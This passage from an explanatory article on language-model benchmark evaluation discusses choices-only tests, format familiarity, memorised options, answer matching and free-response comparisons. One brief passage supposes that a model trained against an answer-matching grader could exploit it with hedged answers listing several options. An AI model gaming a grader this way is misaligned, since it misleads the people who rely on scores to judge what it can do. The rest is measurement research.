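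The first column is stronger evidence than the last. Answers to school maths problems are often small whole numbers, and if a guess were right one time in 20, at least one of 64 guesses would be right 96% of the time. An average success rate of 23.5% per attempt is harder to explain by guessing.

The sample is also small. The old model solved all 29 problems at least once in 64 attempts each, but the true share of problems it would fail to solve in that many attempts might still be as high as 10%. GSM8K is easy for a model trained on so much mathematics, so the result may differ on harder problems.

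Hübotter and colleagues did find signs of new ability on harder problems. After training, the share of AIME 2025 questions that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 40% to 62% (from 12 to about 19 of 30). On CodeElo, a programming test, it rose from 28% to 43%. They note that earlier studies repeatedly found no such rise when the number of attempts was large.

Eight failed attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a question. A question with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a pass@8 of 15%. If training raises that chance to 20%, pass@8 rises to 83%, even though the old model could already solve the question occasionally. Hübotter and colleagues also report improvements with more attempts, which makes it less likely that training only raised the success rate on questions the old model could already solve. Format can still contribute to the improvements,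 because an attempt with an unreadable answer counts as a failure.

### Why many attempts prove little with four options

Repeated sampling is a poor test when the model has only a few options to choose from. A model that guesses at random among four options misses with probability ¾ each time, so its chance of finding the right answer in eight attempts is 1 − (¾)⁸, or 90%. In 64 attempts it practically always succeeds. Ten options help only a little, since eight random guesses still include the right answer 57% of the time.

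The test would therefore show that almost any model "could already solve" almost any multiple-choice question. For example, it could not have distinguished recovery from a reasoning gain in the ARC results of permutation-aware GRPO.

Counting the correct attempts is better than checking for a single one. On a four-option question, a random guesser is right in 16 of 64 attempts on average, and in 23 or more only about 3% of the time. But over hundreds of questions, a guesser will reach 23 on some of them, and a model that always prefers A will easily reach it whenever the right answer is A.

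The tester could correct for the preference for A by combining repeated attempts with the cyclic orderings, counting a question as solved only if the model is right in all four orderings in the same round. A random guesser manages this once in 256 tries, and a model that always answers A never does. Over eight rounds, the guesser would succeed at least once only 3% of the time. However, the requirement also often fails a model that can answer the question but does so inconsistently. A model that is right 60% of the time in each ordering passes a given round only 13% of the time.

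Answering correctly in every order of the options doesn't show how the model reached the answer. It could have eliminated two implausible options or recognised the right one by its wording. Guo and colleagues showed that a right answer can also come from faulty reasoning, so testers should read some of the model's explanations.

### The same practice for every model

Familiarity with a test can help a model do more than put its answer in the right form. A model that has practised on thousands of multiple-choice questions may also have learned to match option texts to their letters and to compare the options. These skills would raise its score on a new multiple-choice test even if it had never seen any of the questions.

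*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for training a model on exercises like those in a benchmark. It distinguishes this from training on the benchmark's own questions, which is generally regarded as cheating. Developers have legitimate reasons to include practice exercises in their training data, but models that have had more of this training score higher than they otherwise would.

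Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. They tested it on 56 base models, meaning models without the later training that makes an assistant. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated the computation that went into each one as 6 × parameters × training tokens, then fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

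C is the computation, and c is the point where scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models over older ones with the same computation.

The newer models scored 7.3 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths exercises for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by 0.5 points on each test, which is not statistically significant.

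They also varied the answer format. The table gives the gap between newer and older models, in points, for each format. In the first row, the model never saw the options listed, and the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each option.

| | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option texts scored without a list | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Lettered multiple choice | 7.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
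| Lettered multiple choice, after equal practice | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle row are significant. The newer models were better at lettered multiple choice, but they probably didn't know much more science or have better common sense, since the questions and answers are the same in every row. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, because the newer models had no advantage when the options weren't listed.

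Handling letters may explain only part of the advantage. Seeing the options side by side also lets a model rule some out, which can involve real reasoning about the subject, and lets it use hints in their wording. The comparison can't separate these effects from format learning.

### Checking that equal practice works

Equal practice does not seem to make all models alike, which would hide real differences between them. After the additional training, models trained with more computation still scored higher, and computation explained nearly all the variation in MMLU scores.

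Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether the method removes an advantage whose cause is known. They gave some copies of the older models practice questions and left other copies alone. The practised copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had held. When both groups then received the full practice, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

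The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU result. A model trained on 600,000 maths exercises may learn mathematics as well as the answer format. Equal scores after this training suggest that the newer models had already been trained on similar material, but they don't show whether that material taught format or arithmetic. Comparing MMLU scores with and without listed options helps to separate format from subject knowledge, but the same comparison isn't possible for GSM8K because its questions have no answer options.

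Practice also brought out knowledge that the lettered format had hidden. Among the older models, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about 10²² operations of training computation. When the models were given 64,000 practice questions, scores rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth as much. The practice questions came from other tests and can't have covered much of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a model that scores at chance may still know some of the material.

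*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar order within one model's training, where the model could produce facts before it could reliably pick them from a list. It became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000, and at multiple choice after 99,000.

The same approach could test a method that reduces answer-format bias. Suppose a model scores 60% before training with the method and 66% after. The tester then gives both versions the same practice on multiple-choice questions from other tests. If both now score 68%, the method probably only made the model familiar with the task sooner. If they score 68% and 73%, familiarity doesn't explain the 5-point gap, although better use of the answer options still might.

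Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights they can train. They also need to give both versions enough practice, because if the two are still improving at different speeds, part of the gap may just reflect which one started ahead.

### Varying how much the model already knows

Equal practice compares different models, while *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to check for format learning within a single model. Its benchmark has 7,000 tasks, each asking for step-by-step instructions, such as how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker. Another model judges whether the instructions contain a mistake serious enough to prevent success. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 38.5% to 48.6%, but the model might only have learned to write instructions in a format the judge scores highly.

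The first diagnostic keeps the additional training the same and varies how much general pretraining the model has had. A simple format should be about as easy to teach partway through pretraining as at the end, while improvements in the content of answers should depend more on what the model has learned in pretraining.

Chang and colleagues took versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B from different points in its pretraining and trained each one first to imitate reference instructions, then with reinforcement learning. Imitation added 3.4 to 5.4 points at every stage. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a version 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the fully pretrained one.

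The model's visible format mistakes make a purely format-based explanation even less likely. It wrote the wrong number of steps in 6.7% of its answers at the 10% point of pretraining and in 3.4% at the end. The fully pretrained model gained far more even though it had fewer of these mistakes to correct.

Reinforcement learning needs some good answers to reward, and the early version started with fewer of them. It scored about 16% before the additional training, compared with about 22% for the later version. That difference seems too small to explain why the later version gained more than five times as much.

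The result is still compatible with recovery. A finished model has more knowledge for training to bring out, and Chang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities from pretraining. Their diagnostic separates learning a simple format from producing better content, but it doesn't show whether the model could have produced that content before training.

Applying this method to multiple choice would require some care, because the format may be hard for an early version of a model. If the model can't yet match option texts to letters, it may gain little from practice for that reason alone. Also testing each version without listing the options would show how much it knew at that stage.

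### Training on one topic

The second diagnostic uses the same starting model but restricts the topics in the training data. If training on cooking mainly teaches the answer format, the model's instructions for electronics should improve about as much as its instructions for cooking. If it mainly teaches the subject, most of the gain should be in cooking.

One could train a model only on multiple-choice biology questions and then test it on multiple-choice questions in biology and law. Gains of 6 points in biology and 1 in law would suggest that it learned biology. Gains of 6 and 5 would be harder to interpret, because they could come from familiarity with the format or from better general reasoning. Asking the law questions in another format would help distinguish these explanations.

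A gain limited to one topic may also come from memorised text. Chang and colleagues tested this by adding the source web pages for some of their tasks to Olmo 3 7B's training data up to ten times. The model learned to predict these pages almost word for word, but its score on the related tasks rose only from 14.0% to 17.3% after one exposure and was 16.5% after ten. The biggest gain for a larger version of the model was 6.1 points.

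Multiple-choice tests are probably more vulnerable to memorisation than tests that ask a model to write instructions. A model only has to recognise one phrase it has seen before to answer a multiple-choice question, but to write good instructions it has to reproduce a whole series of steps without a serious mistake.

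## Scores without the question

Testers can hide the questions to find out how much of a score the options alone can explain, as Ovcharov did with the examination for judges. Any score above chance in this *choices-only* test can't come from understanding the question.

On the latch question, the model would see only the four combinations of S and R. Each is the right answer to some question about latches, so the list gives few clues. Other lists contain more hints. The model may also remember a list from its training data, or infer the question from the choices, which takes knowledge and some reasoning. A high choices-only score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

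### Questions made of random words

The random-word test in *ABCD*, which Nowak, Cadet and Chin call NonsenseQA, takes the meaning out of the options too. It has 1,000 questions of five to twenty random words, each with four options, one of them marked correct at random. Knowledge and reasoning can't help, so a model should score 25%. Yet two of the 13 open models they tested averaged over 95%, and the weakest averaged 40%.

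The models were copying from the worked examples, five solved nonsense questions at the start of each prompt. Nowak and colleagues had moved the correct answers in both the examples and the test to the same letter. If all five examples had the answer A, so did all 1,000 test questions, and a model that copied the previous answer got everything right. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the earlier answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't, but it still averaged 67%.

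An ordinary test mixes the letters in its examples, so it wouldn't produce such scores. According to the paper's appendix, all models scored about 25% when the correct answers were in random positions, but the detailed results don't confirm this. Their column for the original arrangement has scores as high as 99.4%, and the averages are only correct if that column is one of the four runs with moved answers.

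### Dashes instead of letters

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letter in front of every option with a dash and told the models to write out the whole answer. A small text-comparison model matched each reply to the most similar option. The table shows averages over the 13 models.

| | Letters | Dashes and full text |
|---|---|---|
| NonsenseQA, examples moved with the test answers | 66.8% | 34.7% |
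| CommonsenseQA, examples moved with the test answers | 79.3% | 74.7% |
| CommonsenseQA, examples left alone | 73.9% | 74.3% |

The scores on NonsenseQA must have fallen mostly because the dashes and full-text answers removed the pattern the models were copying. If the new format had confused the models, their average would also have dropped on CommonsenseQA with ordinary examples, but it barely changed. The other CommonsenseQA row shows the pattern's effect on real questions, where moving the answers in the examples added about 5 points with letters and less than half a point with dashes.

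The format lowers some models' accuracy. On GPQA, where the examples also stayed as they were, GPT-OSS-20b fell from 45.6% to 36.7%. Across five real benchmarks, the new format cut the variance of accuracy between arrangements to about a third, but on MMLU-Pro it made no difference on average.

Not every model fell to chance on the nonsense questions. According to the conference summary of *ABCD*, most models that had scored 95% dropped to roughly 25%. The two that had averaged over 95% dropped to 49% and 54%. They may have copied the position of the correct option, which was still the same as in the examples. Writing out the answer helped more than the dashes did. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-14B kept high scores with dashes but no full-text answers.

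NonsenseQA could also test a method for reducing answer-format bias. If training with the method raises a model's score on nonsense questions, the model has become better at using patterns in the test. But an unchanged score doesn't rule out that the model exploits the answer options, because random words contain no hints.

### Showing only the options

Real options do contain hints. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. The models answered with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows some of the choices-only results.

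| | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Given only the answer choices, the full-size GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, compared with about 25% for guessing. Reasoning significantly raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When the models could also see the question, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 combinations (27 according to the paper's introduction).

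When Balepur and colleagues raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high, the model wrote much longer explanations, but its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly. Longer reasoning didn't significantly improve accuracy with the question either, so this result doesn't show that the missing question limited the gain.

On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, so the options alone could account for their whole score. With reasoning, they scored noticeably higher with the question than without it, so at least some of that score depended on the question.

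Prompting may miss many of the hints in a test's options, because the model isn't told which ones to look for. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of it. On MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, they reached 51% without seeing the question or its image. Ordinary training on multiple-choice questions could teach the same hints, since it also includes the options.

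### What models write when they guess

Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote for ARC answers they chose without seeing the question. The models often recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, or guessed what the question was. Sometimes they used shallow hints, for example by picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

In one item, the question is which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

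A model's explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore made three checks:

- They compared answers with and without reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict, so asking for an explanation didn't greatly change what they chose.
- They gave the explanations to GPT-5, which could tell which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time.
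- They altered the options of 42 questions, for example by listing the right answer twice or replacing an option with "banana". The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

These checks would catch an explanation that contradicts the answer or omits something obvious, but they could miss a model that has memorized the right option and then generates a plausible reason for it. Balepur and colleagues call the explanations "soft evidence", which seems fair.

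### Memorised options

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, attribute most choices-only success to memorization. They tested 17 base models on six benchmarks, and Qwen2-72B scored over 50% on four of the benchmarks without seeing the questions. Shuffling the options barely changed accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the choices-only average went from 38.4% to 38.2%, so a preference for certain letters can't explain the scores.

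Cao and colleagues then kept each right option but replaced the three wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B's choices-only accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. If the right option had been attractive on its own, the model should have kept choosing it. They suspect that models memorize particular sets of options. But a model that infers the missing question from the options would also do worse, because options from four different questions don't indicate which one is being asked.

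A training experiment supports their explanation more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects and held out 15 others. Choices-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in the subjects used for training, and from 27.7% to 36.5% in the held-out subjects. Memorisation can therefore produce a high choices-only score, but the experiment doesn't show how often it did so in the 17 original models, whose training data outsiders couldn't inspect. The smaller rise can't come from memorising the held-out questions, and may reflect hints common to many MMLU questions or familiarity with the format.

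Cao and colleagues turned this into a detector for memorised questions, called OPD. It hides the question, shuffles the options four times, and flags the item if the model is right at least twice. In their test, OPD caught 84.7% of the memorised questions. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 26% of the clean ones, the same share that random guessing would produce. Requiring four right answers cut the share of clean questions flagged to about 5%, but caught only 58.3% of the memorised ones.

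OPD is hard to judge as a detector because the memorised questions in its test came from HellaSwag and the clean ones from MMLU. A model trained on 5,000 HellaSwag questions may have learned hints that apply across that benchmark, and OPD would then flag those questions even if the model had memorised none of them. A fairer test would use trained and untrained questions from the same benchmark.

### Answering without the video

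A model can exploit the answer options even when their labels and order hardly affect its score. The clearest case comes from video benchmarks. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash questions from six of these benchmarks, with and without the video. Without the video, the model saw only the question and the options. They also shuffled the options and replaced the letters with digits.

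| | Chance | No video | With video | Shuffled | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 68.3% | 68.2% |

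Without the video, the model kept an average of 51% of its accuracy, partly by chance. It kept an average of 29% of its above-chance accuracy, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. Shuffling or relabelling the answer options never moved a score by more than 1.3 points, so testing only for sensitivity to labels and order would have revealed almost no problem.

The evidence of robustness is limited. Piercy and colleagues decided in advance to count a change of up to 2 points as negligible, and only 9 of their 18 confidence intervals stayed within that margin. They also compared total scores rather than flip rates, so individual answers may have changed in both directions. On Perception Test, the model answered 376 of the 454 digit-labelled questions with a letter anyway, and the scoring program accepted letters that matched the correct answer's position.

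Exploiting the options explains some of the surviving score, but not all of it. With the question in view, the model may also have known what usually happens in such a scene. To look for hints in the wording, Piercy and colleagues tried five simple rules that use no model, such as picking the longest option or the one least like the others. The best rule for each benchmark scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. They chose it after seeing the results, so someone who had to pick a rule in advance would probably do worse.

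The scoring program can also hide how well a model does when part of the input is removed. On QBench-Video, the benchmark's own program scored one run without the video at 17.3%, well below chance, because it rejected answer letters in brackets. A more lenient program scored the same replies at 50.8%.

Piercy and colleagues also tested when the options help. They used three agent systems, which search a video in several steps before they answer, and withheld the options until the final choice. In all 18 combinations of system and benchmark, the score came within 3.4 points of the usual one. The options therefore helped mainly with choosing an answer rather than finding evidence, but the systems can still use hints in the wording when they make that choice.

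### When a good guess takes reasoning

A model that answers correctly from the choices alone may still be using the knowledge that the question tests. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the can just because it's the only drink. It could instead use what it knows about materials to notice that the other items don't break down naturally, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that.

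The *BenchMarker* toolkit tries to separate the two by having models answer without seeing the question and then write down what they think the question was. Another model judges whether this guess means the same as the original question.

In a similar comparison, Balepur and colleagues found that when models that tried to guess the question chose the right ARC option, their guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong option. This gap is less striking than it looks, because a model that settles on a wrong option will usually write a question which that option answers, and such a question can hardly match the original. The 83% is more informative, but a model could also recognise the right option first and then invent a question to fit it. None of the guesses repeated the original word for word, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the models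 had seen the questions in training.

Even if a model correctly reconstructs the question from the answer choices, that isn't enough for a reasoning gain as defined here. The ability depends on a list that contains the right answer, so it won't carry over to other formats. People rarely supply such a list when they ask a model something.

The choices-only test shows that a model can score points on a benchmark without seeing the questions, but not that it earns those points the same way when it does see them. A model that scores 50% without the questions and 90% with them may have properly solved every question it got right in the full test.

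To explain a rising score, testers need both the ordinary score and the choices-only score from before and after the change. Suppose a method raises the ordinary score from 60% to 66%. If the choices-only score stays at 40%, better use of the options alone is an unlikely explanation, although recovery or format learning could still account for the gain. If the choices-only score rises to 46%, better use of the options alone could explain the whole gain. But a model that has learned more science would also get better at ruling out false options. It would help to check whether the newly solved questions are the same ones the model can now answer without seeing them.

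Refusals can distort this comparison. Cao and colleagues left out chat models because these may have learned to reject a list of options with no question. Balepur and colleagues prompted their models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices-only accuracy on ARC with reasoning fell from 53.5% to 49.1%. They attributed such drops mainly to models declining to answer. A method that only makes a model more likely to guess would therefore raise its choices-only score too.

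## Scores without the options

Hiding the questions shows how many points a model can score from the options alone. When the options are hidden instead, the model has to produce an answer itself, without choices to compare, eliminate or guess from. If a method has improved a model's reasoning, the gain should also appear in this free-response form. A gain that appears only when the options are visible probably has another cause.

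The latch question is easy to ask without options because it has one correct answer, which the model can write as "S=1, R=1" or "both inputs high". Many other questions make little sense without their options, and grading free text is harder than matching a letter. Scores in the two formats can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to what the model understands.

### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

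Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and presented the questions in five ways.

| Presentation | What the model sees | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options | Reasons, then picks a letter |
| Options first | The question and the options | Reasons, then picks a letter |
| Free response | The question | Reasons, then writes its own answer |
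| Options last | The question, and the options only after it has reasoned | Picks a letter immediately |
| None of the above | Any of the lists above, with one option replaced by "No other option is correct" | As above |

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options first than in free response. (OpenAI's o3 must be an exception if it belongs in this group. It scored 77.3% in free response, so its gap can't exceed 22.7 points.)

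One innocent explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest option. Raman and colleagues looked for this in questions that a model got right with the options and wrong without them. It explained about 23% of these cases for reasoning models, which always write out their reasoning before they answer, and between 18% and 86% for the other models.

Nearly every model Raman and colleagues could compare did better when it saw the options before reasoning than when it saw them only afterward, even after a correction for what it could score from the options alone. They conclude that multiple choice is still a good guide to free-response ability if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options.

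Most reasoning models can't meet that condition, because they start reasoning again when the options appear. Qwen3 was an exception, since its reasoning can be switched off for the second step. For the other reasoning models, withholding the options at first doesn't remove the options' influence, which limits what two-stage prompting can show about these models.

A model can give the right free answer and then pick the wrong letter. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 67.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Llama-3-8B. To keep these mistakes from distorting their comparison, Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the letter was right.

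### Separating guesses from other help

Some of the gap between the two formats is luck, because a model that has no idea still picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time. A simple model of test-taking estimates how much. Suppose a language model knows the answers to some questions and gets those right in both formats. On all other questions, it fails in free response and guesses evenly among the k options in multiple choice:

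expected choice score = free score + (1 − free score) ÷ k

Subtracting this expected score from the actual one gives the points that guessing can't explain. Rearranged, it is the formula that Raman and colleagues use for what they call exploitation:

E = (choice score − 1/k) − free score × (k − 1)/k

A model might score 0.60 on a test in free-response form and 0.80 when each question has four options. Out of 100 questions, it answers 60 correctly without the options, and random guessing on the other 40 would add an average of 10 correct answers. Its expected multiple-choice score is therefore 0.70, so E is 0.10. Guessing explains half of the 20-point gap, and the options helped in some other way with the remaining 10 questions.

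"Exploitation" is a broad name for that help, and E doesn't distinguish between its forms. The model may have used hints in the wording, ruled out two options with real knowledge and guessed between the other two, or tried each option in an equation to see which one fits.

E also has a maximum, which it reaches when the model gets everything right with the options:

largest possible E = (1 − free score) × (k − 1)/k

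If there are four options, the maximum E is 0.17 for o3, which has a free score of 0.773, and 0.45 for a model with a free score of 0.40. Among the reasoning models, the three with the highest E all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Raman and colleagues attribute this partly to the maximum, since nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with the options. A lower E therefore doesn't show that a strong model relies less on the options than a weak one.

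### Grading answers in the model's own words

The formula assumes that the free score is accurate, so every right answer that the grader marks wrong inflates E. Raman and colleagues graded with a program that compares numbers and formulas. If the key is 0.333 and the model writes 0.3333, the program marks it wrong because it penalises unneeded precision. With the options visible, the same model would pick 0.333 and get the point. Some of their large gaps may come from such cases.

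Answer matching can also handle replies written in ordinary language. A second language model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply means the same as the reference. This is usually easier than judging the reply without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the question.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues compared several ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B on hard maths problems, where a program can reliably check the free answers. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

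π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each pass half of the replies, they would agree on half of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, π is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

| Scoring method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
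| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text | 0.07 |

Because the value for multiple choice is low, a correct letter is weak evidence that the model could have solved that problem without the options. In 85% of the disagreements, the model earned the point on multiple choice but not on free response.

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. The two methods often differed on which problems they counted as solved.

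Maths answers are easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues also had people grade replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. When recent large models graded the replies, they agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. But the human graders also used the reference answers, so an error in those answers would mislead both people and models.

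They also did not test whether a model can exploit the matcher. On the latch question, a model could write "S=1, R=1, or possibly S=0, R=0", and the matcher might accept it. If a model is trained on rewards from a matcher, testers should measure its gain with a different grader and read some of the replies.

### Questions that need their options

Some questions need their answer options. "Which of the following is true?" has no single answer without them. "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" looks complete, but a model could reasonably answer "infrared radiation", and a grader whose reference answer is "heat" might reject it.

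Raman and colleagues removed questions that contained phrases such as "Which of the following" or that ended mid-sentence, which left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. They graded free answers only where the correct answer was a number or formula their program could read. Chandak and colleagues had two people check whether each question was specific enough and had only one right answer. This check removed more than half of the questions, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those that remained.

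Despite the loss, the tester can still compare formats by computing both scores on the questions that remain, but the result covers only those questions. For example, a model might gain in free response on physics problems with numerical answers, while its gain on law questions, most of which the filter removed, comes entirely from using the answer options.

### The same questions in both formats

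In a matched comparison, a model answers each question with and without the options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this method with six chatbots that could search the web. The questions came from one day's BBC reports and had five options each.

Across 850 pairs of replies, the chatbots scored 86.9% with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models did the grading. If the chatbots had either known each answer or guessed, their scores without the options would predict 76% to 77% with them, which leaves about 10 points for other help from the options. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 answers given without options, but no people graded these answers, so any mistake all three made would have gone unnoticed.

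The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, but some were so far apart that a format effect might not have changed the order. In the main part of the study, which used only multiple choice, their scores ranged from 69.0% to 95.6%. Removing the options lowered scores by anywhere from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro (on a smaller set of questions) to 22 for GPT-4o mini. A weaker model has more questions left to guess, so its score should drop more even if it is no better at using the options.

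Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models and found that rankings changed in free response. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably, while several of OpenAI's models rose. So whether the format changes a ranking depends on which models are in it. A ranking is also a poor way to compare one model before and after a change, where the size of the gain matters more than the model's place.

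*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for individual questions about recordings that last from ten minutes to more than two hours. Language models graded each free-form answer against a list of criteria. An answer passed if it earned at least 80% of the credit and failed if it earned at most 20%. The table shows the results for five commercial models as shares of all model-question pairs.

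| | Free response passed | Free response failed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues set aside the other 39% or so of the pairs, whose free answers were partly correct. An answer needed almost no credit to avoid failing, so missing details alone don't explain the 19%.

Per 100 pairs, the models failed 34 in free response. Guessing among four options would have got 8.5 of these right in multiple choice, but the models got 19 right. They also passed 27 in free response but chose the wrong option on 6 of them. The know-or-guess model doesn't allow for these 6 errors, because it assumes that a known answer is right in both formats.

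E is the net of the two effects. Here it would be only 10.5 − 6 = 4.5 extra right answers per 100 pairs, although the options helped in 10.5. A small E can therefore result from large effects in opposite directions. In one of the reverse cases, all five models summarised a passage correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

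A reasonable objection to all these comparisons is that recognising an answer and producing it are different abilities. A person can know someone and still not recall their name until they see it. Similarly, a model that picks the right option but fails in free response may understand the subject well enough.

One question in the audio test asks when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. The options are 08:24, 09:10, 08:12 and 06:42, and all five models correctly chose 08:12. Without the options, they answered 04:55, 08:44, 01:14, 08:31 and 05:28. Two of them quoted the sentence that opens the testimonial, so they had identified the right event but not its time.

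The models could not have found the right answers by picking the option nearest to their own estimate, because that option was wrong in all five cases. They must have used the list in some other way. They may have compared the four moments in the recording, which would be a real ability, or used some hint in the list.

Checking the options can also take far less work than finding the answer without them. Suppose the question is "What is the smallest prime factor of 8,051?" and the options are 71, 79, 83 and 89. A model can divide 8,051 by each option and stop at 83, after three divisions. Without the options, it would have to try every prime from 2 upwards and would reach 83 on its 23rd division, unless it knew a shortcut. Improving a model's division may therefore raise its score a lot with the options but only a little without them.

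A gain that appears only in multiple choice can reflect a real improvement in checking answers, though it doesn't meet the definition of a reasoning gain. Testers can measure checking directly by showing the model one candidate answer at a time and giving it the point only if it accepts the right answer and rejects all the wrong ones. The model then can't compare options, though a candidate's wording may still reveal whether it is right.

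The objection also applies when the free-response score doesn't rise. A model may have learned how a latch works but still fail to produce the term that the reference answer requires, so the improvement wouldn't show up in the score. A flat free-response score is therefore evidence against a reasoning gain, but not proof that the model learned nothing.

### Removing only the right answer

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) keeps the list of options but replaces the correct one with "None of the other answers". On the latch question, this would replace "S=1, R=1" as option D. The model would have to determine that the latch allows each of the other three combinations and then choose D.

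Removing the right option from the list prevents a model from choosing it because it remembers the answer from its training data or picks up hints in the option's wording. Hints in the wrong options remain, so a model may still be able to reject them without understanding the question.

Sixteen models were tested on more than 13,000 MMLU questions and told to reply with only a letter. The table shows some of the English results.

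| | Original options | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Across all 16 models, average accuracy fell from about 66% to 30%. The reported average loss is 57% because each model's drop is divided by its original score. On a Spanish university entrance exam that was never public, the average loss was 50%.

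Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models rely heavily on memory. The smaller drop on the private exam is consistent with this, but that exam also covers different subjects at a different level. Their comparison of languages counts against this interpretation. They argue that memory should help most in a test's original language, so the drop should be larger there, but on both tests the average drop was slightly larger in the translated version.

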